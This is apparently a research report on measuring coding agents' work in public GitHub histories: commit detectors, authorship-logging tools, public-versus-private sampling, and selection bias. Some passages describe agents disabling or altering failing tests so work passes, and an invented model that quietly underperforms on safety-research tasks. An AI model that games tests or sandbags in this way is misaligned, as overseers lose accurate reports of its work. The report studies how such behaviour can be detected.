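The results for commits of similar size may slightly understate how well a detector can work. To match Claude Code's long messages, the researchers had to choose human commits with unusually long messages. Those commits are the most likely to be unlabelled agent work, which a detector could not separate from labelled agent work. Still, the low scores give no reason to think that Claude Code's code has a distinctive style that a detector could rely on.

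The results for unseen agents are more worrying for anyone trying to find hidden agent use. TF-IDF had learned the vocabulary of particular agents, which was almost useless for a new one. XGBoost kept more of its ability to rank commits, but it found only 0.5 percent of Claude Code's commits at the cut-off that had worked best for the other agents. Cursor, Devin and Jules were easier to detect when absent from training, and XGBoost scored at least 0.893 on each. However, they contributed few commits, and the detector had trained mostly on Claude Code's messages, which are similarly long.

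The detectors identified Copilot's commits partly by traces of how maintainers had merged them. Copilot usually starts a pull request with a commit called "Initial plan". GitHub's default squash-merge message lists the original commits, so this phrase often ends up in the message on the default branch. Horikawa and colleagues excluded such lines from TF-IDF's input, along with co-author trailers. When they put them back, its ROC AUC for Copilot commits of similar size rose from 0.737 to 0.907. Much of that gain would disappear if maintainers edited the message or chose a different merge method.

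This dependence may also explain why the XGBoost model trained on June 2025 data became worse at detecting Copilot and then partly recovered without retraining. Its ROC AUC for Copilot was 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. "Initial plan" lines appeared in 26.3 percent of Copilot's messages in February 2026 but only 8.8 percent in April, before becoming more common again. The lists of commits typical of squash merges also became less common and then recovered. GitHub began letting Copilot work without a pull request in March, which could have contributed to the drop but wouldn't explain the recovery. Anyone using this detector to track Copilot's activity might have reported a decline that spring, even if developers were using Copilot as much as before.

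The median human commit message in these repositories grew from 7 words before AI assistants to 9 in the latest period, and human commits began to change more lines per file. Part of this change may be unlabelled agent work. XGBoost separated agent commits more easily from human commits made before agents (ROC AUC 0.841) than from current ones (0.792). If people keep writing longer messages, or agents start writing shorter ones, message length, the detectors' most useful clue, will become less informative.

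## Recording authorship while the code is being written

Some tools record an agent's part in a commit while the agent is working, whereas detectors have to infer it afterwards from the evidence that remains. Two of these tools, Entire and Git AI, rely on hooks, which are commands that the agent's harness runs at fixed points, such as before and after each edit.

Entire saves the session log and links it to the commit. Git AI saves a list of which lines came from which session. GitHub already stores a log of every Copilot cloud agent session, so since March 2026 the agent has included a link to the log in each commit message.

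| | Entire | Git AI | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a record | A commit during or after a session | Each edit, file write or shell command by the agent, then the commit | Each commit by the agent |
| What it contains | Prompts, replies, tool calls, names of changed files, counts of agent and human lines | Line numbers for each session, with the agent, model, human author and a link to the log | A link to the session log |
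| Where it is | The project's repository or a separate one | Line records in the repository, logs elsewhere | Link in the commit message, log on GitHub |
| Who can read it | Anyone who can read that repository | Line records: anyone who can read the repository; logs: the developer or team | Anyone with access to the repository |

### Session logs linked to commits

While a session runs, Entire keeps snapshots of the files on temporary branches on the developer's machine. When the developer or the agent commits, Entire writes a permanent record called a checkpoint and adds its identifier to the commit message in an "Entire-Checkpoint" trailer. According to Entire's *Security & Privacy*, the developer can delete this trailer before committing. The next push uploads the checkpoint along with the code unless the developer has turned that off.

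Entire originally kept all of a project's checkpoints on one branch, "entire/checkpoints/v1". In July 2026, Marvin (2026) announced an option to give each checkpoint its own Git reference, so that several agents could save their work at once without competing for the branch. New projects now use this option by default. An ordinary copy of a repository includes its branches but not these references, so researchers who look only for the old branch will miss the newer projects' logs.

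Entire counts agent and human lines by checking what the developer has changed before each agent run and again at the commit. It doesn't try to keep a permanent author for every line. Entire's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an experimental blame command that labels each line "AI", "MX" (mixed) or "HU" (human) according to the commit that introduced it. A line the developer edited by hand inside an "AI" commit is still labeled "AI". "HU" means only that the commit has no checkpoint crediting an agent, so agent work that Entire failed to log would also be labeled "HU".

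### Line-by-line records in Git notes

A Git note is text attached to a commit without changing the commit. Git AI uses notes to store the authorship of individual lines. Just before an agent edits a file, a hook marks everything changed since the last check as the developer's. Just after the edit, another hook marks the new changes as the agent's. When a commit is made, Git AI combines these marks into one note.

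If an agent writes a 40-line file and the developer then corrects line 12 by hand, the note would assign lines 1–11 and 13–40 to the agent's session. To find a line's author later, Git AI uses Git blame to get the commit that last changed the line and the line's number in that commit, then looks up that number in the commit's note.

Git AI's statistics count added lines with no record of origin separately. This is more cautious than Entire's "HU" label, because it doesn't automatically treat those lines as human work.

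The notes contain no prompts or replies. According to Git AI's *git-ai*, the tool has stored session logs outside Git since version 1.0, partly to keep secrets and personal data out of repositories. The logs stay on the developer's machine or go to a store the team controls.

### What survives a rewritten history

Git attaches a note to a commit's identifier, which changes when the commit is rewritten. Git AI therefore has to detect each rewrite and build notes for the new commits, which the project says usually takes 5 to 100 milliseconds. A trailer is part of the commit message, so Git copies it automatically. Entire gives this as one reason for choosing trailers. It also says that ordinary pushes omit notes unless someone configures Git to include them, and that hosting sites support notes inconsistently.

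| Event | Entire | Git AI | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer amends the commit by hand | Link stays; blame labels the commit as a whole | Changed lines become the developer's | Link stays; nothing marks the changed lines |
| Rebase | Link moves with the message | Git AI rebuilds the notes | Link moves with the message |
| Squash merge | Link survives if the new message includes the trailer | Git AI combines the notes | Link survives if the new message includes the trailer |
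| Contribution from a fork | Log stays in the contributor's fork by default | Notes have to be copied from the fork | Link moves with the commit; log stays on GitHub |

In the earlier table-export example, a squash merge made Git attribute all 280 lines to whoever had opened the pull request. If Git AI works as intended, its note would still assign 252 lines to the agent and 28 to the developer. But the note covers only lines in the finished code, so it would omit the line that disabled the test. Anyone looking for that line would need the session log, which Entire's trailer or Copilot's link could lead to.

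Those links depend on the commit message. Entire's *Checkpoints* warns that GitLab, another hosting site, drops the trailers in squash merges by default, so projects have to change a template to keep them. A "fixup" can remove trailers too. The checkpoints still exist, but the commit history no longer links to them.

A surviving link can also mislead readers. If a maintainer cherry-picks one commit, its trailer links to a log that may describe several other changes the project never adopted.

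When someone squash-merges through a hosting site's web page, the new commit is created on the site's servers, where Git AI isn't running. Projects can have an automated job rebuild the authorship notes after the merge, but contributors who don't use Git AI leave no notes to rebuild from.

Session logs can be lost when a contribution comes from a fork. Entire normally uploads a contributor's checkpoints to the contributor's own fork, even if the original project has a separate repository for checkpoints. This keeps private conversations out of someone else's repository. But after the merge, the original project has a trailer whose log exists only in the fork, and the contributor may delete the fork.

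### Where Git AI lost or misassigned lines

Git AI's change logs describe many failures of this kind. In April 2026, *Attribution coverage and better prompt telemetry* announced a fix for a bug that dropped notes when someone resolved a conflict during a rebase. Other rebases had attached notes to unrelated merge commits. The tool had also counted agent-written lines between an agent's edits as human, and had left old prompts in some notes on purely human commits.

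Git AI's June update, *Improved Attribution and Harness Engineering*, reports that several teams had lost notes or found them misattributed after squash merges, rebases and pull requests from forks. The developers fixed these cases and added tests for them.

According to Git AI's *Changelog*, some teams still lost attribution under heavy load, and the developers rebuilt the whole system for carrying notes through rewrites. They now test it with random sequences of operations. In repositories that received about 1,000 commits an hour, some users' notes never reached the server because too many people were uploading at once.

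Other losses came from changes to the agents rather than from Git. Copilot's command-line tool renamed the tools its agent calls, Codex's desktop app sent tool names in a form Git AI didn't recognize, and Cursor introduced a new editing tool. Each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI's developers noticed and adapted. Anyone comparing agents during those weeks could have seen Copilot's recorded share of the code fall because its tools had been renamed.

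The change logs don't give error rates, so it is hard to say how much these faults distorted the totals. Most of the faults would have made agents' contributions look smaller. Updating the software doesn't by itself correct notes written by earlier versions, although Git AI can rebuild notes for past merges in bulk, so researchers using older notes need to know which version wrote them.

According to its website, Git AI is now part of OpenAI, whose Codex is one of the agents the tool measures. That is no reason to distrust the counts, but it makes independent checks more valuable.

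### Agent Trace, a shared format

Records from different tools are hard to compare because each tool has its own format. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft specification for a shared format. Each record lists files and ranges of lines, and can name the model, link to the conversation and classify the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" covers both a person's edits to agent code and an agent's edits to human code, so the label alone doesn't show who wrote the first version.

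The format can also store a hash, a short code calculated from the text of a range of lines. If the lines move to another file unchanged, a tool can recognise them by their hash. Editing even one character changes the hash, so a tool cannot use it to recognise revised code.

*Agent Trace* lets the tools that adopt it decide where to store the records and what to do with them after a rebase. In Git projects, a record identifies the code's version by a commit identifier, which changes in a rebase. Jujutsu, another version-control program, gives each change an identifier that stays the same when someone amends or rebases it, and *Agent Trace* can use that identifier instead.

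The draft specification is still rough. It doesn't require a record to name a commit, although the record's line numbers are of little use without one. The schema requires a two-part version number, such as "1.0", but the specification's example of a minimal valid record uses "0.1.0", which a strict checker would reject.

Much of the industry supports the idea. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, Git AI and Google's Jules among the backers. In April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early interest from teams and rated the idea "Assess", a recommendation to look into it.

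### What the records miss

If a developer pastes a function from a chatbot in a web browser into the project, no agent hook runs, and Git AI counts the function as human or of unknown origin. Copying agent code within a project used to cause the same error. Version 1.0 of Git AI fixed this, but moving a file with `git mv` is still a known gap.

Simultaneous work is also difficult to attribute, because Git AI's basic method assigns every change between the two hooks to the agent. It could therefore credit the agent with lines that a developer types in the meantime. This will rarely matter during a file edit, which takes a fraction of a second, but it is more likely to matter during a shell command, which can run for several minutes.

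Coverage varies by product. Entire supports Copilot's command-line tool but not Copilot in Visual Studio Code or on GitHub's website. Git AI has supported Codex since February 2026, so earlier Codex work has no notes unless someone reconstructed them. A developer who switches between supported and unsupported tools may leave a detailed record of only part of the work.

Other logs exist, but outsiders cannot read them. On Git AI's team platform, only the person who ran a session can read the raw log. VS Code's *Save, sync, and query session history* describes an experimental feature that uploads Copilot sessions to the user's GitHub account, where they stay private unless the user shares them. Even a company's own auditors may not see everything, because GitHub's audit log for enterprises omits the prompts employees send to Copilot from their own machines. Some companies therefore collect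 these prompts with their own hooks.

Logs can disappear as well. Users can delete Copilot sessions from their own machines, but GitHub only lets them archive cloud sessions. Entire deletes its temporary snapshots after a successful push once the session has ended. The remaining checkpoint contains the conversation and the names of the changed files, but not a full copy of the code at each step. To see exactly what a file looked like partway through a session, researchers have to reconstruct it from the tool calls.

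### Privacy, effort and value

A complete log is useful when something goes wrong. Scarlett (2026), in *The Entire CLI*, notes that a diff (the list of changed lines) doesn't show what the developer asked for or which alternatives the agent tried. With the log for the date parser, a reviewer could see that the agent had first altered the test and that the developer had stopped it. An investigator could use the same log to check whether a security flaw came from the prompt, the agent or a later edit. Studies such as SWE-chat also need these logs.

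A session log can contain more than code. Developers paste error messages, customer records and passwords into prompts, and agents read files that nobody meant to publish. Anyone can read Entire's checkpoints in a public repository. Entire removes text that looks like a password or key before saving a checkpoint, but it calls this a safety net and tells users with sensitive data to keep their repositories private.

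Entire's redaction has considerable gaps. By default, it doesn't detect email addresses or phone numbers. It never redacts images, so a screenshot of a customer's account would reach the server intact. Users can add a language model that finds names and other personal details, but it works only with the older single-branch storage, so projects that use the new default storage upload their checkpoints without this check.

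Entire sensibly advises developers to read their checkpoints before the first push, but the log of a long session can take far longer to read than the resulting code. So many developers will probably skip the check or keep their logs private. The public logs are then likely to come from people with little to hide or people who haven't thought about what they are publishing.

Employers can also use authorship records to monitor developers. Git AI sells dashboards that show team leads their team's usage patterns, contributors and live activity. Developers who expect a manager to see how much they delegate to agents may prompt differently or switch to a tool that leaves no record.

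Publishing Git AI's notes while keeping the logs private avoids much of the exposure. Outsiders could then count agent-written lines, and con/serve's *Git AI* suggests that such counts could support authorship claims in scientific publications. The notes would be of little use for studying whether agents tamper with tests, because they omit every line that the agent or developer removed before the commit.

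As another compromise, Entire lets a project keep its code public and store its checkpoints in a separate private repository. The project's auditors can then read both, but outside researchers find a trailer pointing to a log they can't open.

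## How public repositories differ from private and company code

Outsiders can read a public project's code even if they can't open its session logs. Most work on GitHub happens in private repositories, where outsiders can't read the code or the logs.

Curation hides some of the work done in public projects, but keeping whole projects private hides far more. If a company's agents write a million lines in a private repository, none of those lines appear in a public history, no matter how many the developers keep.

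### How much work is private

GitHub's annual report on site activity, *Octoverse* (2025), counted 4.97 billion contributions to private repositories and 1.12 billion to public ones, so about 81.5 percent were private. The data cover September 2024 to August 2025, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* (2025).

63 percent of GitHub's 630 million repositories were public. The average public repository had about 2.8 contributions, and the average private one had about 21. Because a typical public repository has so little activity, researchers usually exclude those below a minimum level, which introduces its own bias.

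The private share of contributions seems to have stayed the same in 2026, although the volume more than doubled. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of the next Octoverse report, gives 2.5 billion contributions to public repositories in the year to September 2026. In *‘We see more developers building and pushing way more projects’*, Bhatia (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as putting all contributions at 13.5 billion. If both figures cover the same period and count the same things, 11 billion contributions, or 81.5 percent, were private.

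That figure is a share of contributions. GitHub evidently counts these differently from commits, since @IT reports 34.3 billion commits for the same year. The figure also doesn't measure companies' share of the work, because private repositories include homework, personal projects and unfinished work that developers will publish later, while many companies publish some of their code. GitHub's figures also exclude code that companies host on their own servers.

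### Measured and plausible differences

GitHub's totals show how much work is private but not how it differs from public work. Most of the evidence on that question is indirect and comes from differences among public repositories or from figures that combine public and private ones.

| Setting | Measured | Plausible for company code |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Agents' use varies by industry among public repositories | More internal tools and links between business systems |
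| Age and size | Younger public projects adopt agents more often | More old systems with poor documentation |
| Review rules | 44% of sampled merged agent pull requests had a human reviewer other than the author | More compulsory review |
| Permitted tools | Claude Code accounts for 69% of SWE-chat sessions | A short list of approved agents and models |
| Supervision | Users push back on about half of prompts in SWE-chat | Tighter limits on what agents may do alone |
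| Reasons to publish | Some open-source work starts in private repositories | Few reasons to publish code that competitors could use |

GitHub classified a sample of public repositories by industry, and @IT reports that the rate of agent-created pull requests was about 9 percent in construction but under 3 percent in mining, agriculture and health care. More than 40 percent of the repositories in those three industries mentioned AI, compared with about 25 percent in construction, so mentions of AI are a poor guide to agent use. Private code at a hospital or mining company may follow a different pattern from these public repositories.

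Agent use also varies by programming language. Agents took part in about 40 to 44 percent of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, but in 21 to 34 percent of those in Java, C# and C++. Company code probably contains more Java and C# than public code does, so agents may contribute to a smaller share of it than of public TypeScript projects.

Project age is harder to interpret. Robbes and colleagues found that agents were more common in younger public projects, but that larger and more mature projects otherwise adopted them at similar rates to smaller ones. Agents might still behave differently in old code, which adoption rates don't measure. Kumar and colleagues, cited in the same paper, observed 19 developers using Cursor and found that the main obstacle was the agent's lack of unwritten project knowledge. Developers who supplied it had more success.

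An old company system probably depends on a lot of such knowledge. Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents may struggle more with undocumented legacy code but less with well-structured internal libraries. So it is uncertain whether agents do better or worse on company code than on public code, and the answer could vary by company.

Tool restrictions could have a large effect. @IT reports that 61 percent of the Copilot users who chose their own models in September 2026 used more than one, and that no model received as much as 25 percent of the requests. If an employer approves only one model, developers may give it tasks for which they would otherwise have picked another. The model's mistakes on those tasks would reflect the employer's policy as much as the model's own tendencies.

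Employers may also have a financial reason to prefer closer supervision of agents. In SWE-chat, vibe coding cost a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 for sessions in which the user and agent both wrote code. A company that pays per token might discourage vibe coding, while a hobbyist on a fixed subscription might not notice the difference. But these costs leave out the developer's time, which is usually a company's largest expense.

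The reasons for publishing may matter most, because they can depend on how the work turned out. A developer who publishes a portfolio will choose projects that went well, and a company that has found passwords in a repository's history has a strong reason to keep that repository private. A project that an agent damaged badly may never become public, even if the developer had meant to share it.

### How datasets narrow the public sample

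No study examines all of public GitHub, and the rules for choosing projects exclude most of it. Horikawa and colleagues, who tried to detect agent commits without labels, chose their repositories in three steps.

| Condition | Repositories left |
|---|---|
| At least 100 stars and one pull request by a studied agent | 12,994 |
| Created before 29 March 2020 | 5,550 |
| At least 400 commits in each of three 15-month periods | 1,227 |

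One more repository had no usable commits, which left 1,226, or 9.4 percent of those that had passed the first step. These conditions suited the study because the researchers needed projects with plenty of commits from before and after AI assistants arrived, so that they could check whether human commits had changed.

The same conditions make the sample a poor guide to agents' work in general. @IT reports that new repositories have produced about 55 percent of all commits on GitHub since June 2026. Horikawa and colleagues exclude all of these repositories from their sample and acknowledge that it doesn't represent private or recently created projects.

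Agents also seem to do much less of the work in these established projects than across GitHub as a whole. They made 6 percent of the commits in the sample's latest period, which ended in August 2026. Across GitHub, according to @IT, more than 40 percent of the pull requests developers opened in September 2026 started from an agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March. The two figures differ in unit, period and how agents were recognised, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, 6 percent is probably far too low an estimate for GitHub as a whole.

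SWE-chat has no minimum number of stars, but it includes a session only if the repository's licence allows redistribution and the developer has pushed Entire's logs to a public branch. The included sessions come mostly from end-user applications and developer tools.

A single repository can noticeably affect the results, because about 16 percent of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. If half of those sessions showed a habit found nowhere else, that habit would appear in 8 percent of all sessions. People who build a logging tool may well use agents in unusual ways, so researchers should check whether a finding holds without that repository.

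Claude Code accounts for 69 percent of the sessions in SWE-chat. This is partly because it was the first agent Entire supported, as Baumann and colleagues note. Results for the whole dataset therefore mostly describe one company's product, and differences between agents may reflect when their users started logging.

Entire changed where it stores logs in July 2026, which could narrow the sample further because Baumann and colleagues describe collecting logs only from the old branch. Unless they have adapted their method, long-standing Entire users will make up a growing share of SWE-chat.

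### Figures from inside companies

Companies can observe work that never becomes public, but the numbers they report often don't measure agent authorship. Robbes and colleagues cite a study by Murali and colleagues of CodeCompose, a Meta tool that suggests code as developers type. Developers accepted 22 percent of its suggestions, and it generated 8 percent of the company's code.

CodeCompose's 22 percent acceptance rate isn't comparable with the 59.4 percent of agent-written lines that reached a commit in SWE-chat. CodeCompose offers unrequested suggestions, so developers are likely to ignore most of them, whereas an agent writes code after a user asks for it. A developer can also accept a suggestion and delete it before committing, which lowers the share of lines that reach a commit but not the acceptance rate.

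Experiments can also record rejected code, though they don't necessarily study company work. Robbes and colleagues cite Becker and colleagues' 2025 experiment, in which experienced open-source developers accepted only 44 percent of what the AI generated. The developers used early-2025 tools interactively, so the figure is weak evidence about agents that now complete whole tasks alone.

In more recent GitHub data from @IT, projects merged 90 percent of agent-assisted pull requests within two weeks in September 2026, up from 83 percent in February. The rate for other pull requests stayed at about 86 percent. @IT notes that the industry and open-source rankings use only public repositories, which implies that the merge rates include private ones.

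The combined figure puts limits on the private rate. If p is the private merge rate, q the public one, and private repositories have the same 81.5 percent share of agent-assisted pull requests as they do of contributions, then:

- 0.815 × p + 0.185 × q = 90 percent

The private merge rate would be 94.5 percent if projects merged 70 percent of public pull requests, and 87.7 percent if they merged all of them. It would therefore fall between those values for any public rate of 70 percent or more. The least certain part of this estimate is the assumed private share of 81.5 percent, because agents could be more or less common in private pull requests than in private work generally.

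A private merge rate of around 90 percent would, like public merge rates, exclude attempts that developers discarded before opening a pull request. GitHub's figures also don't separate organizations that require review, such as a bank, from individuals who merge everything.

### Why studies disagree about how often agents ask questions

The best company data to compare with SWE-chat come from Anthropic. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (McCain, Millar, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use the company's agents. Baumann and colleagues restricted part of their analysis to Claude Code so that they could compare the results.

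In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0 to 3.2 percent of turns, depending on the coding mode. Baumann and colleagues call this much lower than the rate McCain and colleagues reported, but turn lengths were broadly consistent between the studies. SWE-chat's median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

The studies could disagree because they count questions differently, or because developers of public projects leave less for the agent to ask about. These developers may write more precise requests, and the most common type of user in SWE-chat kept a stable goal and corrected details meticulously.

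Baumann and colleagues illustrate clarification with a call to AskUserQuestion, a Claude Code tool that offers the user a set of options. If they counted only these calls, they missed questions that the agent typed at the end of an ordinary reply. It is also unclear whether requests to approve a plan count as clarification. SWE-chat contains 8,601 calls to AskUserQuestion and 2,966 to the tool that presents a finished plan, so including the plan requests would raise the count by about a third.

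Suppose that in 1,000 turns an agent uses the question tool 30 times, ends its reply with a typed question 60 times and presents a plan 10 times, never doing two of these in the same turn. The same behaviour gives a rate of 3 percent if researchers count only the tool, 9 percent if they add typed questions and 10 percent if they also add plans.

Session length also affects the share of turns in which an agent asks a question. SWE-chat has about 13 prompts per session, so an agent that asked two questions in every five sessions would ask in about 3 percent of turns. If another group's sessions were half as long, the same number of questions per session would raise the rate to about 6 percent.

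The Claude models and the product may also have changed between the two studies. Researchers could separate these explanations by applying one definition to both sets of sessions and comparing similar tasks from the same months. Until then, the gap is weak evidence that agents ask fewer questions in public projects than in private ones.

### Behaviour tied to rare kinds of work

Some behaviour may appear mainly in work that public projects rarely contain, such as AI safety research. In an invented example, a model puts less effort into coding tasks described as safety research and doesn't tell the user. It completes 50 percent of these tasks, compared with 60 percent when the same tasks are described as having a different purpose.

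If a model did worse on tasks described as safety research, public commits would be very unlikely to reveal it. If one task in every 1,000 were described that way, a drop of 10 percentage points on those tasks would lower the overall completion rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Someone who looked only at safety projects would see a weak result without knowing that the model could have done better. Finding out would take an experiment in which the model attempted the same tasks with and without the safety description.

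Matching public and private projects by language, size and type of change would not remove this kind of difference, because the coding is the same and only the stated purpose differs.

### Correcting for the mix of projects

If the main difference between public and private code is the mix of projects, researchers can correct for it by reweighting. They measure how often a behaviour occurs in each kind of public project, then average those rates, weighting each by that kind's share of private projects.

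In an invented example, agents disable a failing test in 6 percent of changes to small applications and 2 percent of changes to large systems. Small applications account for 80 percent of changes in the public sample but 30 percent of a company's changes.

| | Small applications | Large systems | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of the behaviour | 6% | 2% | |
| Public mix | 80% | 20% | 5.2% |
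| Company mix | 30% | 70% | 3.2% |

The public rate is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2 percent. With the company's mix of projects, the rate is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2, or 3.2 percent. Applying the public rate to the company would overestimate the problem by 2 percentage points, even though agents behave the same way in both places within each kind of project.

The correction works only if the rates for small applications and large systems are the same in public and private code. Suppose the company's small applications have a rate of 9 percent, because its developers work to tight deadlines, and its large systems have a rate of 5 percent, because their tests are old and unreliable. The company's true rate is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5, or 6.2 percent. Reweighting has moved the estimate from 5.2 to 3.2 percent, further from the true rate.

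Agent behaviours can appear at different rates in public and company commits even if agents behave the same way in both, because people edit and select their work before it appears there. Suppose agents disable a test in 10 percent of their attempts at small changes. If public developers catch and undo 40 percent of these cases and company reviewers catch and undo 80 percent, disabled tests remain in 6 percent of public changes and 2 percent of company changes. A researcher who compared only the commits might conclude that the company had a better agent, although the difference came from how many cases people caught.

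Dividing projects into finer categories, such as by language, age and review rules, can make the assumption more realistic. But each category needs enough public examples, and some kinds of private work have almost none. For example, reweighting cannot produce a rate for safety research from a sample that contains none. Researchers also need to know the company's mix of projects, which is usually private too.

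Without assumptions about private code, the public rate puts only loose bounds on the rate for GitHub as a whole. If 81.5 percent of changes are private and the public rate is 5.2 percent, the overall rate could be as low as 1 percent, if the behaviour never occurs in private code, or as high as 82.5 percent, if it always does. Assuming that the private rate is at most double the public one narrows the range to 1–9.4 percent, which is still wide.

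A small sample of private changes would help more than a larger public one. If a company let auditors check 500 randomly chosen changes and they found the behaviour in 3.2 percent, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points, assuming the changes were independent, which is precise enough to rule out a true rate of 6.2 percent. The auditors would still see only what the company's developers had committed, unless they could also read the session logs.

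## What curated histories can show about how agents behave

To learn about a model's dispositions from published commits, a researcher has to estimate how much people filtered out. The researcher also has to show that the behaviour comes from the model rather than from the user, the instructions or the software around it.

### From the visible rate to the true rate

Let q be the share of agent changes that show some behaviour, such as disabling a failing test. Suppose people publish changes with the behaviour with probability k₁ and changes without it with probability k₀. The rate in the public history is then:

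- Visible rate = q × k₁ ÷ (q × k₁ + (1 − q) × k₀)

If agents make 1,000 changes and disable a test in 100 of them, q is 10 percent. When people publish 30 of those 100 changes (k₁ = 0.3) and 720 of the other 900 (k₀ = 0.8), the visible rate is 30 out of 750, or 4.0 percent. If people were less strict and published 60 of the 100 (k₁ = 0.6), the visible rate would be 60 out of 780, or 7.7 percent.

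If a project tightened its review in this way, the rate would fall by almost half even though the agents behaved as before. If the project had also switched to a new model that month, the new model would look better than the old one.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of changes with the behaviour divided by the number without it:

- Visible odds = true odds × k₁ ÷ k₀

The gap between the visible rate of a behaviour and its true rate depends on how likely people are to publish changes with the behaviour, relative to other changes. If a project rejects half of all changes regardless of the behaviour, the visible rate still matches the true rate. But if people are a quarter as likely to publish changes with the behaviour, a visible rate of 4 percent corresponds to a true rate of 14.3 percent. If they are twice as likely to publish them, the same visible rate corresponds to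 a true rate of 2.0 percent.

The formula also assumes that people either publish a change as it is or discard it. In practice they often repair it. If people had repaired and published 50 of the 70 rejected changes in the first example, the visible rate would be 30 out of 800, or 3.75 percent.

Researchers have rarely measured k₁ and k₀. Merge rates come closest, but they cover only the last stage of selection. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that projects merged 86.6 percent of Codex's security-related pull requests and 49.6 percent of Copilot's. This gap would distort a comparison of the two agents if projects were especially strict about Copilot's security changes, but it might not if they also merge less of Copilot's other work.

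Merge decisions may do little to filter agents' changes by whether they include tests. Qi and colleagues studied agents' attempts to make software faster and detected no association between including a test and being merged. Past merge rates and the agent's track record predicted the outcome better than any group of measures describing the fix's content. If maintainers decide largely on reputation, most filtering of specific behaviours happens earlier, in private, and merge rates can't measure it.

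### Wrong labels and squashed commits

Missing labels usually make agents and people look more alike. Suppose agents show a behaviour in 4 percent of commits and people in 1 percent, a gap of 3 points. If agents wrote a fifth of the commits a study counts as human, the measured human rate becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.6 percent. The measured gap shrinks to 2.4 points, four-fifths of its true size.

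This calculation assumes that unlabelled agent commits show the behaviour as often as labelled ones. Developers who remove labels may check the code more carefully than others, or less. If the unlabelled agent commits had a rate of 8 percent, the gap would be only 1.6 points. If it were above 16 percent, people would appear to show the behaviour more often than agents.

Squash merges can raise the share of commits that show a behaviour, even when the agent's behaviour is unchanged, because they leave fewer and larger commits in the history. If each of five independent commits has a 4 percent chance of showing the behaviour, the single commit made by squashing them has a chance of 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5 percent. With seven commits, close to the highest project average that Bock and colleagues found, the chance would be 24.9 percent.

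A later commit may also undo the behaviour, as when the developer re-enabled the test in the table-export example, so the squashed commit doesn't show it. If people undid half of all cases before the merge, the rate for five commits would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. The rate would also be lower if the behaviour tended to recur within the same pull request. In the extreme case, where all five commits show it or none do, squashing leaves the rate at 4 percent.

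### Testing a claim about mocks

The finding that agents add mocks to tests more often than people do is a good one to try these calculations on. Hora and Robbes started with 114,098 GitHub projects that had at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. They kept the 2,168 that were written mainly in TypeScript, JavaScript or Python and contained files for Claude Code, Copilot or Cursor. The 48,563 labelled agent commits came from 1,219 of these projects.

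The researchers used a program to find mocks by searching the test code for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". A commit counted if it introduced at least one new such name. The researchers checked 100 of the commits by hand, and the program had classified 94 of them correctly.

| | Agent commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | 48,563 | 1,206,315 |
| Changed tests | 11,035 (23%) | 158,326 (13%) |
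| Added mocks to tests | 3,934 | 40,966 |
| Share of test-changing commits that added mocks | 36% | 26% |
| Share of all commits that added mocks | 8.1% | 3.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the 36 percent as a share of all agent commits, but it is a share of those that changed tests.

Part of the 10-point gap reflects which projects use agents. Hora and Robbes also compared agent commits with other commits in the same project. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36 percent for agent commits and 28 percent for other commits, which they classify as a small difference. In 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27 and 24 percent, which they classify as negligible. Their counts for projects created in 2025 give shares of 34 and 29 percent.

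Selection by developers could explain the overall gap only if it were strong. The odds that a test-changing commit adds mocks are 1.59 times as high for agent commits as for others. If agents added mocks no more often than people, developers would have to publish agents' test changes with mocks 1.59 times as often as those without, for example 80 percent compared with 50 percent. Developers likely do favor changes with mocks to some extent, because a test that replaces a database with a mock is easier to get working. But many developers probably don't care enough about mocks to favor them that strongly. Those who dislike mocks would remove them, and the agents' true rate would then be higher than 36 percent.

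Commit size is a more serious problem. A commit with more test code has more chances to introduce a mock, and one new name is enough for it to count. If every line of test code were equally likely to introduce a mock, whoever wrote it, agents' commits would need only about 1.5 times as much test code to raise the rate from 26 to 36 percent.

Agents tend to make larger changes than humans. Milanese and colleagues found that the median agent-supported pull request changed 93 lines of Java, 1.8 times the human median of 52. Their figures cover whole pull requests in another language, so the ratio may be different for Hora and Robbes's commits. Still, the comparison of mocks didn't adjust for size, which alone could plausibly explain the gap.

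Squash merges could widen the gap further. If agents' work is squashed more often than people's, agents' commits will be larger and contain more mocks for that reason alone.

Missing labels have the opposite effect. All 2,168 projects contain agent files, but 949 have no labelled agent commits, so agents probably wrote some of the "other" commits. If agents wrote a fifth of the other commits that changed tests, and those commits added mocks at the same rate as labelled agent commits, the rate for people would be about 23 percent, and the true gap between agents and people would be 12 points instead of 10.

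Instructions can raise or lower the rate at which agents add mocks to tests. Home Assistant, a home automation project, tells Copilot in its instruction file to mock external services, and 61 of its 87 agent commits that changed tests added mocks. The project browser-use forbids mocks except for the language model itself, and only five of its agent commits added any. Agents with identical dispositions could have produced both results by following their instructions. Two of the five browser-use commits seem to break the rule, which makes them better evidence of a preference for mocks than Home Assistant's 61.

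Labelled agent commits add mocks more often than other commits in projects where agents are active. It is less certain that agents would add more mocks than people when writing the same amount of test code. Hora and Robbes didn't assess whether each mock was necessary, which they left for future work, so their results don't show whether agents add too many.

### What session logs show

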